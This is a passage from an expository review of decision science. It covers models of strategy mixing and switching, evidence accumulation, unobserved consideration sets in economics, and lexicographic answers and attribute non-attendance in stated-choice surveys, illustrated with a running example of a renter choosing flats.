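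In these formulas, each strategy has the same expectancy for every kind of problem, so if hurried and unhurried problems alternate, the theory predicts the same mix of rules for both. *When to use which heuristic* argues that the theory can explain adaptation when all the problems are of one type, but proposes instead that people learn to make rational use of fallible heuristics. Either kind of learning would probably be slow for Nora, because she finds out how well she chose a flat only after living in it.

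### How many people mix?

A toolbox model is a model in which a person has several strategies and uses each with some probability. With two strategies,

P(A over B) = m × P(A over B under strict priority) + (1 − m) × P(A over B under weighing)

where m is the share of occasions on which the person uses strict priority. A toolbox with enough strategies could fit any record. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, therefore average the likelihood over all values of m and of the error rate, which penalises flexibility in the way described earlier. They tested the method on simulated people who made 80 choices each between options on which the two rules often disagreed.

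| How the simulated person chose | Evidence |
|---|---|
| one rule throughout, no errors | 40 to 1 for the single rule |
| a second rule a fifth of the time, no errors | 19 to 1 for the toolbox |
| each rule half the time, no errors | over a million to 1 for the toolbox |
| one rule throughout, but a coin toss on half the occasions | 4 to 1 for the single rule |
| each rule half the time, but a coin toss on half the occasions | 8 to 1 for the toolbox |

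Doubling the number of choices raised the last figure to 84 to 1.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then analysed an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which feedback favoured either take-the-best or weighing. They used each person's last 48 choices, after learning had largely levelled off. When feedback favoured take-the-best, the toolbox described 16 of the 20 participants better than take-the-best alone did. When feedback favoured weighing, weighted adding alone described 14 of 20 better than the toolbox did. Roughly half of the 40 participants therefore seem to have mixed the two strategies, although the evidence was weak for some of them. The estimated share of take-the-best was 71% when feedback favoured it and 10% when feedback favoured weighing. Adding equal weighting to the toolbox mostly did not improve it enough to justify the extra flexibility.

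The single-rule models in this comparison have a constant error rate, so the method may mistake people who always weigh for people who switch between strategies. Someone who weighs and makes more errors on close choices will be reliable when both rules favor the same option by a wide margin, but erratic on many pairs where the rules disagree. The toolbox model fits this pattern better than a weighing model with a constant error rate, even if the person never uses take-the-best. A fairer test would include weighing models whose error rate depends on how far ahead the better option is.

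Results for a whole group are even weaker evidence that individuals switch strategies. In another simulation, 18 people always used one rule and two always used the other. With few errors, the group-level evidence for a toolbox was again over a million to one, but only because different people used different rules.

### Finding the moment of change

Toolbox models don't account for the order of choices, so they don't detect when a person switches from one rule to another. In 2019, Lee, Gluck and Walsh developed a method for finding such switches, and *Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making* (Lee and Gluck, 2021) extended it. Their Bayesian method uses a spike-and-slab prior, which gives one possibility, such as no switch, a substantial probability and spreads the rest over the alternatives. The extended version estimates how prone each person and the group are to switch,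 and which strategy tends to follow which. Lee and Gluck applied it to data from five earlier experiments.

The order of choices helps distinguish a single switch from random mixing. Suppose Nora takes A ten times and then B ten times, and errs 10% of the time under either rule. One model assumes a single switch, equally likely at any point and in either direction. Another assumes random mixing, with all values of m equally likely. Her record is about 12,000 times more probable under the switch model. If she had alternated between A and B, her record would be much more probable under the mixing model.

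Knowing when a person switched can also help explain why. If Nora switched when the listings grew longer, the analyst can test whether she switches back when they are shorter. But if she had just started working from home, her priorities themselves may have changed.

### One process with an adjustable setting

People who seem to switch strategies may be using a single process and stopping their search sooner on some occasions than on others. Lee and Cummins, in *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004), treat take-the-best as a process that ends as soon as any evidence favours an option, and full weighing as the same process continued until the person has used all the evidence.

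Suppose four attributes have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. One way to measure the evidence from an attribute with validity v is the logarithm of v/(1 − v), which gives 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The person adds up the evidence and stops when one option leads by a set amount. When the choice is between 1000 and 0110, the first attribute puts 1000 ahead by 2.20. Someone who requires a lead of 2 stops there and takes 1000. Someone who requires a lead of 3 continues, and takes 0110 because the second and third attributes put it ahead by 0.04. If the person's required lead varies between 2 and 3 across occasions, the record of choices looks like switching between two rules.

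The two accounts can still make different predictions about search. With a required lead of 2, the person stops after the first attribute if it favours one option. If the first attribute ties and the second favours one option, the person keeps looking. A mixer's chance of stopping would not depend on how reliable the deciding attribute was. In the share-picking experiment, a third of participants always stopped at the first fact that favoured one company, and the others did so in 70% of their choices. Either account could explain that 70%, so researchers would need to check whether those participants kept looking more often when the deciding fact was weak.

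Newell and Lee (2011), in *The right tool for the job?*, compared an accumulation model with a simple strategy-selection model and preferred the accumulation model. They found that people differed from each other but that each person was consistent. This suggests that each person has a fairly stable stopping point, which *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* (2008) interprets as the level of confidence the person wants before choosing.

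*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) connects regression and simple rules through the strength of a prior. In the paper's first model, the learner knows that every attribute's weight is positive and expects the weights to be small. When this expectation is weak, the data determine the weights, much as in regression. As it becomes extremely strong, the data hardly affect the weights, so they all become equal and the learner simply counts each option's advantages.

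Take-the-best needs a second model, in which the prior suppresses the information that ordinary regression uses about how attributes vary together. When the prior is at full strength, each attribute's weight depends only on its own validity. The learner then follows the attribute that most strongly favours one option, which is the most valid attribute on which the options differ. Take-the-best also depends on this choice rule, because the same prior with a majority vote produces equal weighting.

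In simulations with 20 real data sets, a prior of intermediate strength predicted better than either extreme. The simulations show how well a learner could do, and Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people use such intermediate models. They note that simple rules may fit human choices only because they mimic something more sophisticated. The power in Jagadish and colleagues' model is estimated from human choices and forms a similar scale, with take-the-best near one end.

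### Values behind a changing rule

On either account, a priority that Nora shows when rushed may reflect her lack of time rather than her values. Suppose she values flats by the weights 4, 3 and 2, but sorts by quiet when rushed. A logit model will put flat A ahead of B by 1.4 if 80% of her recorded choices were rushed, but B ahead of A by 1.4 if only 20% were. Neither figure describes what she wants, since both depend on how often she was rushed.

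An analyst therefore has to infer Nora's values and her rule in each situation together. *Effort-Based Strategy Selection in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Rath, 2025) models how people choose between optimising and settling for a good enough option, depending on the demands of the task. But the attributes in Rath's experiment were in comparable units, so the researcher did not have to infer how much of one was worth how much of another, whereas Nora's analyst has to infer both this and her rule.

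Nora may put quiet strictly first, or she may weigh it against other things but take a shortcut when rushed. Both hypotheses predict that she takes A when rushed, so even a hundred such choices do not favour one over the other. If she errs 10% of the time, a single unhurried choice of B favours the second hypothesis by 9 to 1, and three in a row favour it by 729 to 1.

Nora's unhurried choices of A are harder to interpret, because she may be following a routine. In Bröder and Schiffer's experiment, most people who were first rewarded for using take-the-best were still classified as using it after weighing began to earn higher rewards. If Nora has spent a month sorting listings by quiet on her phone, she may do the same on a free afternoon. Where possible, the analyst should collect unhurried choices before rushed ones, or ask her to compare A and B in full and say whether any saving would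 change her mind.

The analyst also needs to assume something about when Nora acts on her values. Otherwise, even if she always takes A, she could strongly prefer B but always use a shortcut that leads her to A. It is reasonable to assume that she acts on her values when she has time and full information, but her choices alone cannot confirm this.

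## How do economists detect screening that comes before weighing?

A person can screen and weigh within a single decision. Suppose Nora rules out flats that cost more than £1,200 a month, then weighs quiet against rent among those that remain. Economists call the remaining options her consideration set. They rarely observe this set, because a letting record shows which flat she took and perhaps which flats were on the market, but not which ones she weighed.

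### Adding up over possible shortlists

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, build on an idea that Charles Manski published in 1977, which is to give every possible consideration set a probability. The chance that Nora chooses option j is then

P(j) = sum of π(C) × P(j | C) over every set C that contains j

Here π(C) is the probability that she considers exactly the options in C, and P(j | C) is the probability that she then picks j. If she weighs the options with some noise, P(j | C) is the logit formula applied only to the options in C.

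Suppose Nora is choosing between a noisy flat at £1,000 and a quiet one whose rent varies. Quiet is worth 2 units of utility to her and each £100 of rent costs 0.5, so she would pay up to £400 a month more for quiet. But when the quiet flat costs more than £1,200, she rules it out 95% of the time. At £1,100, the quiet flat gives her 1.5 more units of utility than the noisy one, and she takes it 82% of the time. At £1,300, she would take it 62% of the time if she considered it, but she considers it only 5% of the time, so she takes it about 3% of the time.

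An analyst who observes many choices at these two rents can fit both percentages exactly with an ordinary logit model, using weights of about 4.0 for quiet and −2.5 for each £100 of rent. The model makes Nora seem five times as sensitive to rent as she is, and willing to pay only about £160 for quiet. Its forecasts for other rents are badly wrong.

| Rent of the quiet flat | Nora takes it | Ordinary logit predicts |
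|---|---|---|
| £1,100 | 82% | 82% |
| £1,200 | 73% | 28% |
| £1,210 | 4% | 23% |
| £1,300 | 3% | 3% |

A landlord who trusted the model would avoid raising the rent from £1,100 to £1,200, although the increase would hardly put Nora off. Another landlord who did so might cut the rent from £1,300 to £1,210 and gain almost nothing.

Observing Nora's choices at more rents would reveal the sudden drop in her own record. But renters have different budgets, and when an analyst pools their choices, the individual drops can average out to a smooth curve that looks like ordinary price sensitivity.

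### Estimating the cutoffs

Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, estimate screening rules from final choices. In their model, people never choose an option that fails the screen, and they weigh the options that pass. A conjunctive screen requires an option to meet all of the minimums set for its attributes, a disjunctive screen requires it to meet at least one, and a compensatory screen requires its overall value to be high enough.

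Cutoffs are hard to estimate. If the analyst gradually raises Nora's assumed budget, the fit stays the same until the budget passes the rent of some flat she was offered, and then it jumps. A program that improves the fit by small steps therefore cannot determine which way to move the budget. Gilbride and Allenby use a Bayesian method that treats what the analyst cannot see as missing data and repeatedly draws plausible values for it. The method assigns zero probability to any hard cutoff that would exclude a flat Nora took.

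They applied the model to a conjoint study of cameras, a survey in which people choose among invented products. The conjunctive rule fitted better than the disjunctive one, and they concluded that 92% of respondents screened on one or more attributes. They inferred that figure from people's choices and did not observe the screening directly. A very steep weight can produce nearly the same choices as a cutoff, so the true share could be lower.

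*Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, a later study that used no cameras, bears on why people screen. It uses data from a commercial conjoint study to test a model that gives an economic reason for screening on some attributes and not others. This model fitted better than elimination by aspects, but about as well as an equivalent conjunctive rule. If Nora screens by rent because reading listings takes effort, she might look at more expensive flats if somebody else read the listings for her, but she would not if £1,200 is all she can pay. Because the economic model and the conjunctive rule fit about equally well, the analyst has little basis for choosing between these explanations.

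Some cutoffs may be less rigid than they seem. Swait (2001), in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, argues that people may treat them as "soft", and subtracts a penalty from an option's utility when it violates one. In a simple version,

utility = weighted sum − λ × (amount by which the rent exceeds the cutoff)

Suppose λ is 3 for each £100. Nora would then take the quiet flat 66% of the time at £1,210 and 8% of the time at £1,300. With the hard cutoff, she took it only 4% of the time at £1,210. The two versions therefore differ most just above the cutoff, and they will be hard to tell apart in a survey that skips those rents. Despite the paper's title, Swait's model with a finite penalty is compensatory in the sense used here, because a large enough advantage elsewhere can make up for breaking the limit.

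Ding, Veeman and Adamowicz (2012), in *The influence of attribute cutoffs on consumers' choices of a functional food*, found that some people used cutoffs when choosing food with added omega-3 that might come from genetically modified ingredients. Including the cutoffs significantly improved the model's fit. This is evidence against a plain weighted sum, but a penalty for crossing a cutoff could improve the fit even if nobody had an absolute limit.

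Requirements can also come in combinations. Nora might consider a flat if it is quiet and costs under £1,200, or if it is near work and costs under £1,000. In 2010, John Hauser and colleagues studied such rules, which they called "disjunctions of conjunctions". With enough combinations, a rule can describe any list of acceptable flats by giving each flat its own clause. Hauser and colleagues therefore favoured short rules, and tested them on people's choices of which satellite navigation devices to consider. The short rules predicted new consideration sets better than the alternatives they tried. This is more direct evidence about screening than final choices provide, because the researchers asked people which devices they would consider.

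### Overlooked or disliked?

When Nora passes over a flat, she may dislike it or may not have noticed it. Her choices from a single menu cannot show which is true. Suppose she often faces the same two flats, x and y, and takes x 40% of the time, y 50% and neither 10%. Suppose also that she always takes the best flat she notices, and that noticing one does not affect whether she notices the other.

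- She may prefer y, notice y half the time and notice x 80% of the time.
- She may prefer x, notice x 40% of the time and notice y 83% of the time.

Both accounts give exactly these percentages, but the analyst can tell the two accounts apart by taking y off the menu. Nora will then choose x 80% of the time if the first account is right, but still only 40% of the time if the second is. Manzini and Mariotti proved in 2014 that, for a chooser of this kind, choices from every possible menu determine both the ranking and the chance of noticing each option.

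Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) make a weaker assumption, that removing an option Nora had not considered leaves the rest of her consideration set unchanged. So if removing an unchosen flat changes her choice, she must have considered that flat and preferred the one she originally chose. If her choice stays the same, the analyst cannot tell whether she had considered the removed flat. Some shortlisting procedures also satisfy this assumption, although their axioms differ.

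Menus rarely vary this much outside experiments. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) ran a large online experiment that varied both the menus and the effort needed to consider the options. According to Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, the results were consistent with a model in which each option has its own independent chance of being considered.

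Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that, without further assumptions about tastes, even complete knowledge of demand at every price and income cannot show whether people ignored an option or considered it and disliked it. For any population in which people ignore some options, and prices do not affect which ones, there could be a second population that considers everything and makes exactly the same choices. Each person in the second population has utilities between 0 and 1 for the options their counterpart in the first considered, in the same order as before, and utilities between −2 and −1 for those their counterpart ignored. All these utilities rise with the money left after paying. The second population therefore dislikes the options that the first overlooked, but demand is identical.

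### Asymmetric responses to rivals' prices

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl can infer more by restricting tastes. They assume that an extra pound of rent reduces the utility of every option by the same amount. If everyone considers every option, responses to rivals' prices must be symmetric, so raising flat X's rent by £10 moves as many people from X to Y as raising Y's rent by £10 moves from Y to X.

Now suppose tenants renew their lease without looking around unless something wakes them up. Let μ be the share who wake up, which depends only on the current rent p₀, and let q₀ and qⱼ be the shares of awake tenants who choose to stay and to move to flat j. The observed shares are

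s₀ = (1 − μ) + μq₀

sⱼ = μqⱼ

Raising the rent of flat j changes only the choices of tenants who are already awake. Raising the current rent changes their choices too, but it also wakes others. Since the responses of awake tenants are symmetric, they cancel when the analyst takes the difference:

∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ = (∂μ/∂p₀) × qⱼ

Dividing both sides by sⱼ gives the proportional change in μ. For example, suppose 10% of tenants move to flat j. Adding £10 to the current rent raises this share by 0.9 percentage points, while adding £10 to flat j's rent raises the share who stay by 0.4 points. Dividing the 0.5-point difference by the 10% share gives 5%, so the £10 increase in the current rent raises the number of awake tenants by 5%.

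That gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would consider the alternatives if the current rent became high enough, then subtract the changes in attention between that rent and the actual one. Assuming a specific formula for μ can reduce the range of prices they need.

In their other main model, each option's chance of entering the consideration set depends on its own price. Price cutoffs fit this model. When flat X's rent rises, X loses people both because it is worse value and because it drops off some shortlists. If everyone considers flat Y, the extra loss makes demand for Y respond more to X's rent than demand for X responds to Y's rent. But if people screen only by distance, the two responses to rent are equal, and the method can't detect the screening unless distances vary too.

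### An experiment with known consideration sets

To test the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to choose among products from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection of ten products at random prices, and a product was more likely to appear when its price was higher. Every student made 50 choices and received the product from one of them, plus the unspent money. The researchers then tried to recover both the students' tastes and the products' chances of appearing from the choices, without using the record of what each screen had shown.

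They fitted the consideration model by maximum likelihood and by indirect inference, which means finding parameter values whose simulated choices reproduce the observed pattern of asymmetries.

| | Benchmark | Consideration model, maximum likelihood | Consideration model, indirect inference | Logit that assumes all ten were available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of $1 on utility | −0.173 | −0.196 | −0.157 | −0.054 |
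| Effect of $1 on the log-odds of appearing | 0.15 | 0.137 | 0.133 | none |
| Utility of product 1 relative to product 10 | 0.37 | 1.47 | 0.61 | −1.41 |

The benchmark for utility comes from a logit model that uses the menus the students actually saw. The ordinary logit estimated price sensitivity at less than a third of its true value, because expensive products appeared more often and therefore sold more often. It also underestimated the utility of products that seldom appeared, such as product 1, which students liked more than product 10. The consideration model corrected both errors, although its estimates for rare products were imprecise.

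The experiment is strong evidence that asymmetries can reveal consideration when the assumptions about consideration are right. They were right here because the researchers generated the menus from the same formula they later fitted, and a computer decided what to leave out, so tastes and consideration were unrelated. The basic method assumes that unobserved influences on attention and taste are uncorrelated, but this may not hold when people screen for themselves, since those with the lowest budgets may also care most about small savings.

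Another objection, from Bhattacharya and Martin, is that price responses can be asymmetric even when everyone considers every option, if money matters more alongside some options than others. In their example, money left over counts 1 + λ times as much for people who choose option 1. The price of option 1 then affects demand for option 2 by 1 + λ times as much as the price of option 2 affects demand for option 1. If λ = 0.5, the first effect is 50% larger, and an analyst who assumed the two were equal would mistake the difference for limited consideration.

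Abaluck and Adams-Prassl can partly check for this because their model predicts a particular pattern of asymmetries. Ten products give 45 pairwise differences, and the model that combines both kinds of inattention has only ten rates of change to explain them. In the experiment, they could not reject the model of separate consideration chances, but they did reject a full-consideration model in which price had a different effect for each product.

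The distinction matters for policies that choose on people's behalf. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl studied prescription drug insurance in Medicare, the American programme mainly for older people, where over 90% of members kept their existing plan. If members stay because changing plans is burdensome, moving them to cheaper plans could harm them. The researchers estimated that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

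### Bounds when nobody knows how people screen

Barseghyan and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, do not specify how people screen. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) describes their main assumption as a minimum size for the consideration set. They let consideration depend on tastes in any way. Because of this flexibility, the analyst usually gets a range of possible answers instead of a single one.

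Suppose three flats cost £800, £1,000 and £1,200, and each is one step quieter than the last. A tenant who values each step at more than £200 ranks the flats from most to least expensive, and a tenant who values it at less ranks them in reverse. Suppose also that everyone considers at least two flats, so nobody takes the one they like least. Anyone who takes the most expensive flat must therefore value a step at more than £200, and anyone who takes the cheapest must value it at less. A tenant who takes the middle flat could be either type.

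If 50% of tenants take the most expensive flat, 30% the middle one and 20% the cheapest, and every tenant considers at least two flats, then between 50% and 80% of them value a step at more than £200. If some tenants might consider only one flat, the range widens to between 0% and 100%. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed minimum number of flats considered, which the analyst has to defend on other grounds.

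### Ranked lists and missing sizes

Operations researchers usually want to know what a shop should stock. One approach describes each type of customer by a ranked list of products instead of by utilities. Customers buy the first available product on their list, or nothing if none is available, and the analyst estimates how common each list is. A short list represents a small consideration set. With 20 products, there are 123,520 possible lists of up to four products, far fewer than the number of complete rankings.

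*Modern column generation for estimating single- and multi-purchase ranked list choice models* (2026) compares different limits on the length of the lists. When customers had small consideration sets, the revenue captured by the resulting product selections fell steeply as the limit rose, so modeling customers as more complicated than they are can hurt a shop.

A consideration set can also depend on what else is in stock. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026) describes a customer who might want size 4 but accept up to two sizes larger. If a style is in stock in size 4, she considers only that size. If the 4 has sold out, she considers the 5, and if that has sold out too, she considers the 6. This violates the assumption that each product has an independent chance of being considered.

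When a person chooses repeatedly, an analyst may be able to use their past choices in place of the consideration set. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* gives a sufficient condition for the resulting estimates to be consistent, meaning that they approach the true weights as the data grow. The result holds for logit choices whose probabilities stay the same from one occasion to the next, however the person formed the set. The method suits a commuter who picks among the same routes every day better than it suits Nora, who rarely moves.

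### Refused at any price

Sometimes the analyst does not need to know the consideration set. Bhattacharya and Martin show how to calculate the compensation people would need after a price change, provided the change does not affect what they consider. Suppose the rent of flat X rises by £100. The tenants who would need more than £40 to be as well off as before are those who would still choose X if its rent and their incomes both rose by £40. The analyst can work out their number from demand without knowing whether the other tenants disliked X or never noticed it.

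Price cutoffs break the condition, because a rent increase can remove a flat from someone's shortlist. If this happens to at most 10% of tenants, at least 90% need no more compensation than the largest increase in rent. The rest could need any amount, because a tenant who drops a favourite flat looks the same in the data as one who drops a flat they barely preferred.

Bhattacharya and Martin also describe a case where prices do distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a large enough subsidy would make flat X the best option for anyone who considered it. As the subsidy grows, the share of people who take X approaches the share who consider it. If the share who take X levels off at 70%, the other 30% never considered it.

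That supposition excludes strict priorities. If quiet comes first for Nora and X is noisy, no subsidy will make her take X while a quiet flat is available. Even if she has read the listing, the analyst would count her among the 30% who never considered the flat. To correct the mistake, someone has to show her the flat, make sure she has looked at it, and see whether she still refuses.

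## Do survey respondents who always follow one attribute have strict priorities?

Survey researchers can show respondents any option and check that they have read the description. In a stated choice survey, respondents choose repeatedly between invented options, such as two journeys that differ in time and fare. In a contingent valuation survey, they state the most they would pay for a single change, such as saving a forest. Many countries use stated choice surveys to value travel time, as van de Kaa explains in *Assessment of the value of travel time from stated choice surveys*. Respondents typically describe a recent trip and then choose between trips that differ in at least duration and cost.

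Analysts usually fit a logit model to the choices and calculate

willingness to pay for an attribute = weight on the attribute / weight on cost

If a minute of travel has a weight of 0.05 and a pound of fare has a weight of 0.5, dividing the first by the second implies that people would pay 10p to save a minute, or £6 an hour. Someone who puts time strictly first has no such rate of exchange. As with Nora's weights, their choices give only a lower limit for the ratio. If someone ignores cost entirely, the weight on fare is zero and the ratio is undefined.

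Spash and Hanley (1994), in *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, explain how strict priorities can undermine cost-benefit analysis. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a project is worthwhile if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. The test breaks down if even one loser would need infinite compensation. Edwards, in *Ethical Preferences and the Assessment of Existence Values*, adds that people with an ethical commitment to the welfare of others can still state a willingness to pay, but the figure does not measure their own gain or loss.

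### Refusing to put a price on nature

Spash and Hanley surveyed 125 students and about 200 members of the public in Scotland. Respondents imagined that Crannoch Wood, a remnant of the ancient Caledonian pine forest, would be felled unless the public paid into a trust fund. They stated the most they would give, and those who offered nothing chose a reason from a list. One group also said whether wild animals had a right to protection whatever it cost society, and other groups answered the same question about plants or ecosystems.

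Of 198 members of the public, 148 believed in such a right. Yet 102 of them offered money, while the other 46 offered nothing. The average offer across all 198 people was only £8. Spash and Hanley count the 46 who offered nothing, about a quarter of the sample, as having lexicographic preferences.

Neither group behaved as people with strict priorities would. Someone who puts the wood before everything else should give all they have, as Spash and Hanley acknowledge, or at least everything beyond what they need to live on. Offering nothing makes sense only if they have nothing to spare or object to the question. Of the 198, only 31 offered nothing because they thought the law should protect biodiversity, so at least 15 of the 46 must have had another reason, such as being unable to afford a donation.

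Asking how much money people would accept for the loss of the wood would have been more informative, since someone with a strict priority for the wood would refuse any sum. Spash and Hanley lacked the funds to do this. They discuss a 1991 American wildlife study by Stevens and others, which also put the lexicographic share at about a quarter. But 70% of its respondents gave answers that fitted neither strict priorities nor ordinary trade-offs, and the quarter is four fifths of the remaining 30%.

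Some refusals to make trade-offs are probably sincere. Rosenberger, Peterson and colleagues (2001) conclude in *Dispositions for Lexicographic Preferences of Environmental Goods* that people who see protecting nature as a duty tend to use noncompensatory rules when they express their values.

### Travellers who always take the faster or cheaper trip

Travel surveys give people less reason to refuse on principle, but many respondents still follow a single attribute. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, analysed three Norwegian surveys in which people made several sequences of six or nine choices between two trips. They called a respondent's answers lexicographic if the respondent chose the trip that was best on the same attribute in every choice in a sequence.

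| Respondents | Share with lexicographic answers, by sequence | Attribute they mostly followed |
|---|---|---|
| Car commuters | 21–24% | travel time |
| Public transport users, Oslo | 26–33% | price |
| Bus passengers, Tønsberg | 22–30% | price, or avoiding transfers or delays |
| Car drivers, Tønsberg | 41% | parking fee |

According to Killi and colleagues, shares of a fifth to a third are at the lower end of what such surveys find. *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, a study of out-of-hours medical care, reports 45%.

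But six choices are a weak test, because someone who weighs the attributes and takes the cheaper trip 85% of the time has a 38% chance of taking it six times in a row. Only 6% of the Oslo respondents followed price in all three sequences, and 8% of the car commuters followed travel time in all three.

People with higher incomes were more likely to always take the faster trip, and public transport users with lower incomes were more likely to always take the cheaper one. Killi and colleagues infer that at least some of these answers reflect real preferences. The income pattern is good evidence against random clicking, but people who simplify the choice would presumably also follow the attribute that matters most to them. We therefore can't tell from income whether people were taking a shortcut, following a strict priority or making a steep trade-off, in which they would accept a loss on their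 favourite attribute only for a very large gain elsewhere.

Respondents' own accounts are more helpful, although people can misremember their reasons. Among those with lexicographic answers, only 36% of the car commuters, 32% of the Tønsberg bus passengers and 10% of the Oslo respondents said a single attribute had decided their choices, while most thought several had mattered. Tiredness doesn't seem to be the main cause of lexicographic answers either, since the share of Oslo respondents who always took the cheaper trip fell from 24% in the first sequence to 14% in the third, though some of the other attributes also changed between sequences.

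Killi and colleagues think the main cause was steep trade-offs combined with too narrow a range of levels. For example, in one of their sample questions, a driver could travel for 33 minutes at €1.80 or for 27 minutes at €2.26, so saving 6 minutes cost 46 cents, or €4.60 an hour. The trips also differed in traffic information, which we can leave aside. Each attribute had a best, a medium and a worst level. If the medium time was 30 minutes, the most expensive time saving the researchers could offer this driver was 3 minutes for 46 cents, or €9.20 an hour. A driver willing to pay €10 to save an hour would always take the faster trip, even though she would switch to the slower one if it were cheap enough.

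Widening both ranges in proportion would not help, because 6 minutes for 92 cents is still €9.20 an hour. The researchers would have to widen the range of prices while keeping small differences in time. In most of their questions, they instead set time and price 25% above and below those of the respondent's usual trip.

### Five explanations for the same answers

Suppose Nora answers a survey about flats that differ only in noise and rent, and she always chooses the quieter flat. She may put quiet strictly first. She may be willing to accept more noise, but only for a bigger saving than the survey offers. She may be tired and taking a shortcut. She may be protesting against the idea that tenants should accept money to put up with noise. Or she may not care about rent, perhaps because her employer pays it.

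The researcher can distinguish these explanations by changing the survey. The table shows which flat Nora would take after each change.

| Why she takes the quieter flat | Much bigger savings, long survey | Much bigger savings, short survey | Same, but savings not presented as compensation for noise | Equally quiet flats, different rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | quieter | quieter | quieter | cheaper |
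| Steep trade-off, narrow range | noisier | noisier | noisier | cheaper |
| Shortcut | quieter | noisier | noisier | cheaper, or either |
| Protest | quieter | quieter | noisier | cheaper |
| Indifference to rent | quieter | quieter | quieter | either |

Any two explanations differ in at least one column. For example, offering bigger savings distinguishes strict priority from a steep trade-off, shortening the survey distinguishes it from a shortcut, and offering equally quiet flats distinguishes it from indifference. Killi and colleagues suggest making the first two changes by giving different respondents different ranges of levels or questions of different complexity, but they did not make this comparison in their own surveys. They also warn that wider ranges can make the choices harder and so encourage shortcuts.

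They cite four earlier studies as evidence that more people may trade when the compensation is larger. One of these, Lockwood's *Preference Structures, Property Rights, and Paired Comparisons* (1999), used choices between pairs to identify people with lexicographic answers in a survey about Australian native forests. If Nora refuses a saving of £1,000 a month, that rules out many trade-offs, but she might still accept £2,000.

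### Asking people what they ignored

The last row of the table is a case of attribute non-attendance, which means ignoring one or more of the attributes in a survey. Someone who has strict priorities still uses the lower-priority attributes to break ties, but the analyst can't see this if no two flats in the survey are equally quiet.

The simplest way to measure non-attendance is to ask respondents which attributes they ignored. In *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, Hess (2014) studied 916 British rail travellers, who each made eight choices among three journeys. The journeys differed in fare, time, reserved seats, free wifi and ticket flexibility. Afterwards, respondents said whether they had ignored any of the last three attributes. About two thirds said they had ignored wifi, and 16% said they had ignored all three.

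Their choices suggest otherwise. Hess estimated separate weights for people who said they had ignored an attribute and people who said they had not.

| | Willingness to pay, "considered it" | Willingness to pay, "ignored it" |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket flexibility | £4.31 | £1.36 |
| Reserved seat | £5.67 | £1.11 |
| Free wifi | £5.02 | £1.00 |

All three weights in the "ignored it" group differed significantly from zero. These are group averages, so they could also come from a mixture of people who ignored the attribute and people who didn't. If four fifths of those who claimed to ignore wifi did ignore it, and the rest valued it like everyone else, the average would still be about £1.

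Chalak, Abiad and Balcombe (2016), in *Joint use of attribute importance rankings and non-attendance data in choice experiments*, also found that people who said they ignored an attribute did not give it zero weight. Their respondents chose between shawarma sandwiches in Lebanon, and all could rank the attributes by importance, including several they said they had ignored. Chalak and colleagues also cite eye-tracking research in which people tended to look at an attribute for just as long whether or not they later said they had ignored it. They recommend shrinking the weights of "ignored" attributes instead of setting them to zero. In their data, combining reports of ignored attributes with the importance rankings worked better than using either alone.

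People also ignore attributes for different reasons. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, asked respondents for theirs. Some said the attribute made no difference to them, which is a real preference with a weight of zero. Others said they were simplifying the task, but they turned out not to have ignored the attribute completely. A third group gave protest-like reasons, from which Alemu and colleagues think analysts can learn essentially nothing about preferences.

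### Inferring what people ignored

Analysts can also infer non-attendance from choices with a latent-class model. In the standard version, each attribute either has a weight that is the same for everyone who considers it, or has a weight of zero. With K attributes, there are 2ᴷ combinations, or classes. The probability of one person's choices is

P(choices) = sum of πₛ × P(choices | weights in class s) over all classes s

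where πₛ is the share of people in class s. The analyst estimates the weights and shares together, then reads off how many people ignored each attribute.

Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that this model misclassifies weak preferences as non-attendance. Suppose a balcony has a weight of 0.3 for Nora, so that when two flats are otherwise equal, she chooses the one with a balcony 57% of the time. In eight such choices, she takes the balcony five times. If the model allows only weights of 0 and 3, her choices are about 47 times as probable under 0 as under 3, so the model classifies her as having ignored the balcony, even though her true weight fits her choices slightly better than 0 does.

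Hess and colleagues tested this on three data sets: 368 British rail and bus commuters, 996 British rail commuters and 915 respondents to a survey by the airline LAN. They compared the standard model with one in which the weight on an attribute varies continuously among the people who consider it. These are some of their estimates of how many people ignored each attribute.

| Survey | Attribute | One weight or zero | Range of weights or zero |
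|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus commuters | fare | 44% | 0% |
| | travel time | 53% | 0% |
| | crowding | 79% | 0% |
| | average delay | 81% | 48% |
| Rail commuters | fare | 39% | 16% |
| | travel time | 42% | 11% |
| | free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline survey | fare | 25% | 9% |
| | refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

They also fitted a model with two weights for each attribute, neither fixed at zero. This model fitted much better than the standard one in all three data sets, and for most attributes even the lower weight was clearly different from zero. Among the rail and bus commuters, for example, about half had a fare weight of 11.7 and the other half had one of 0.8, so the second group cared much less about fares but did not ignore them.

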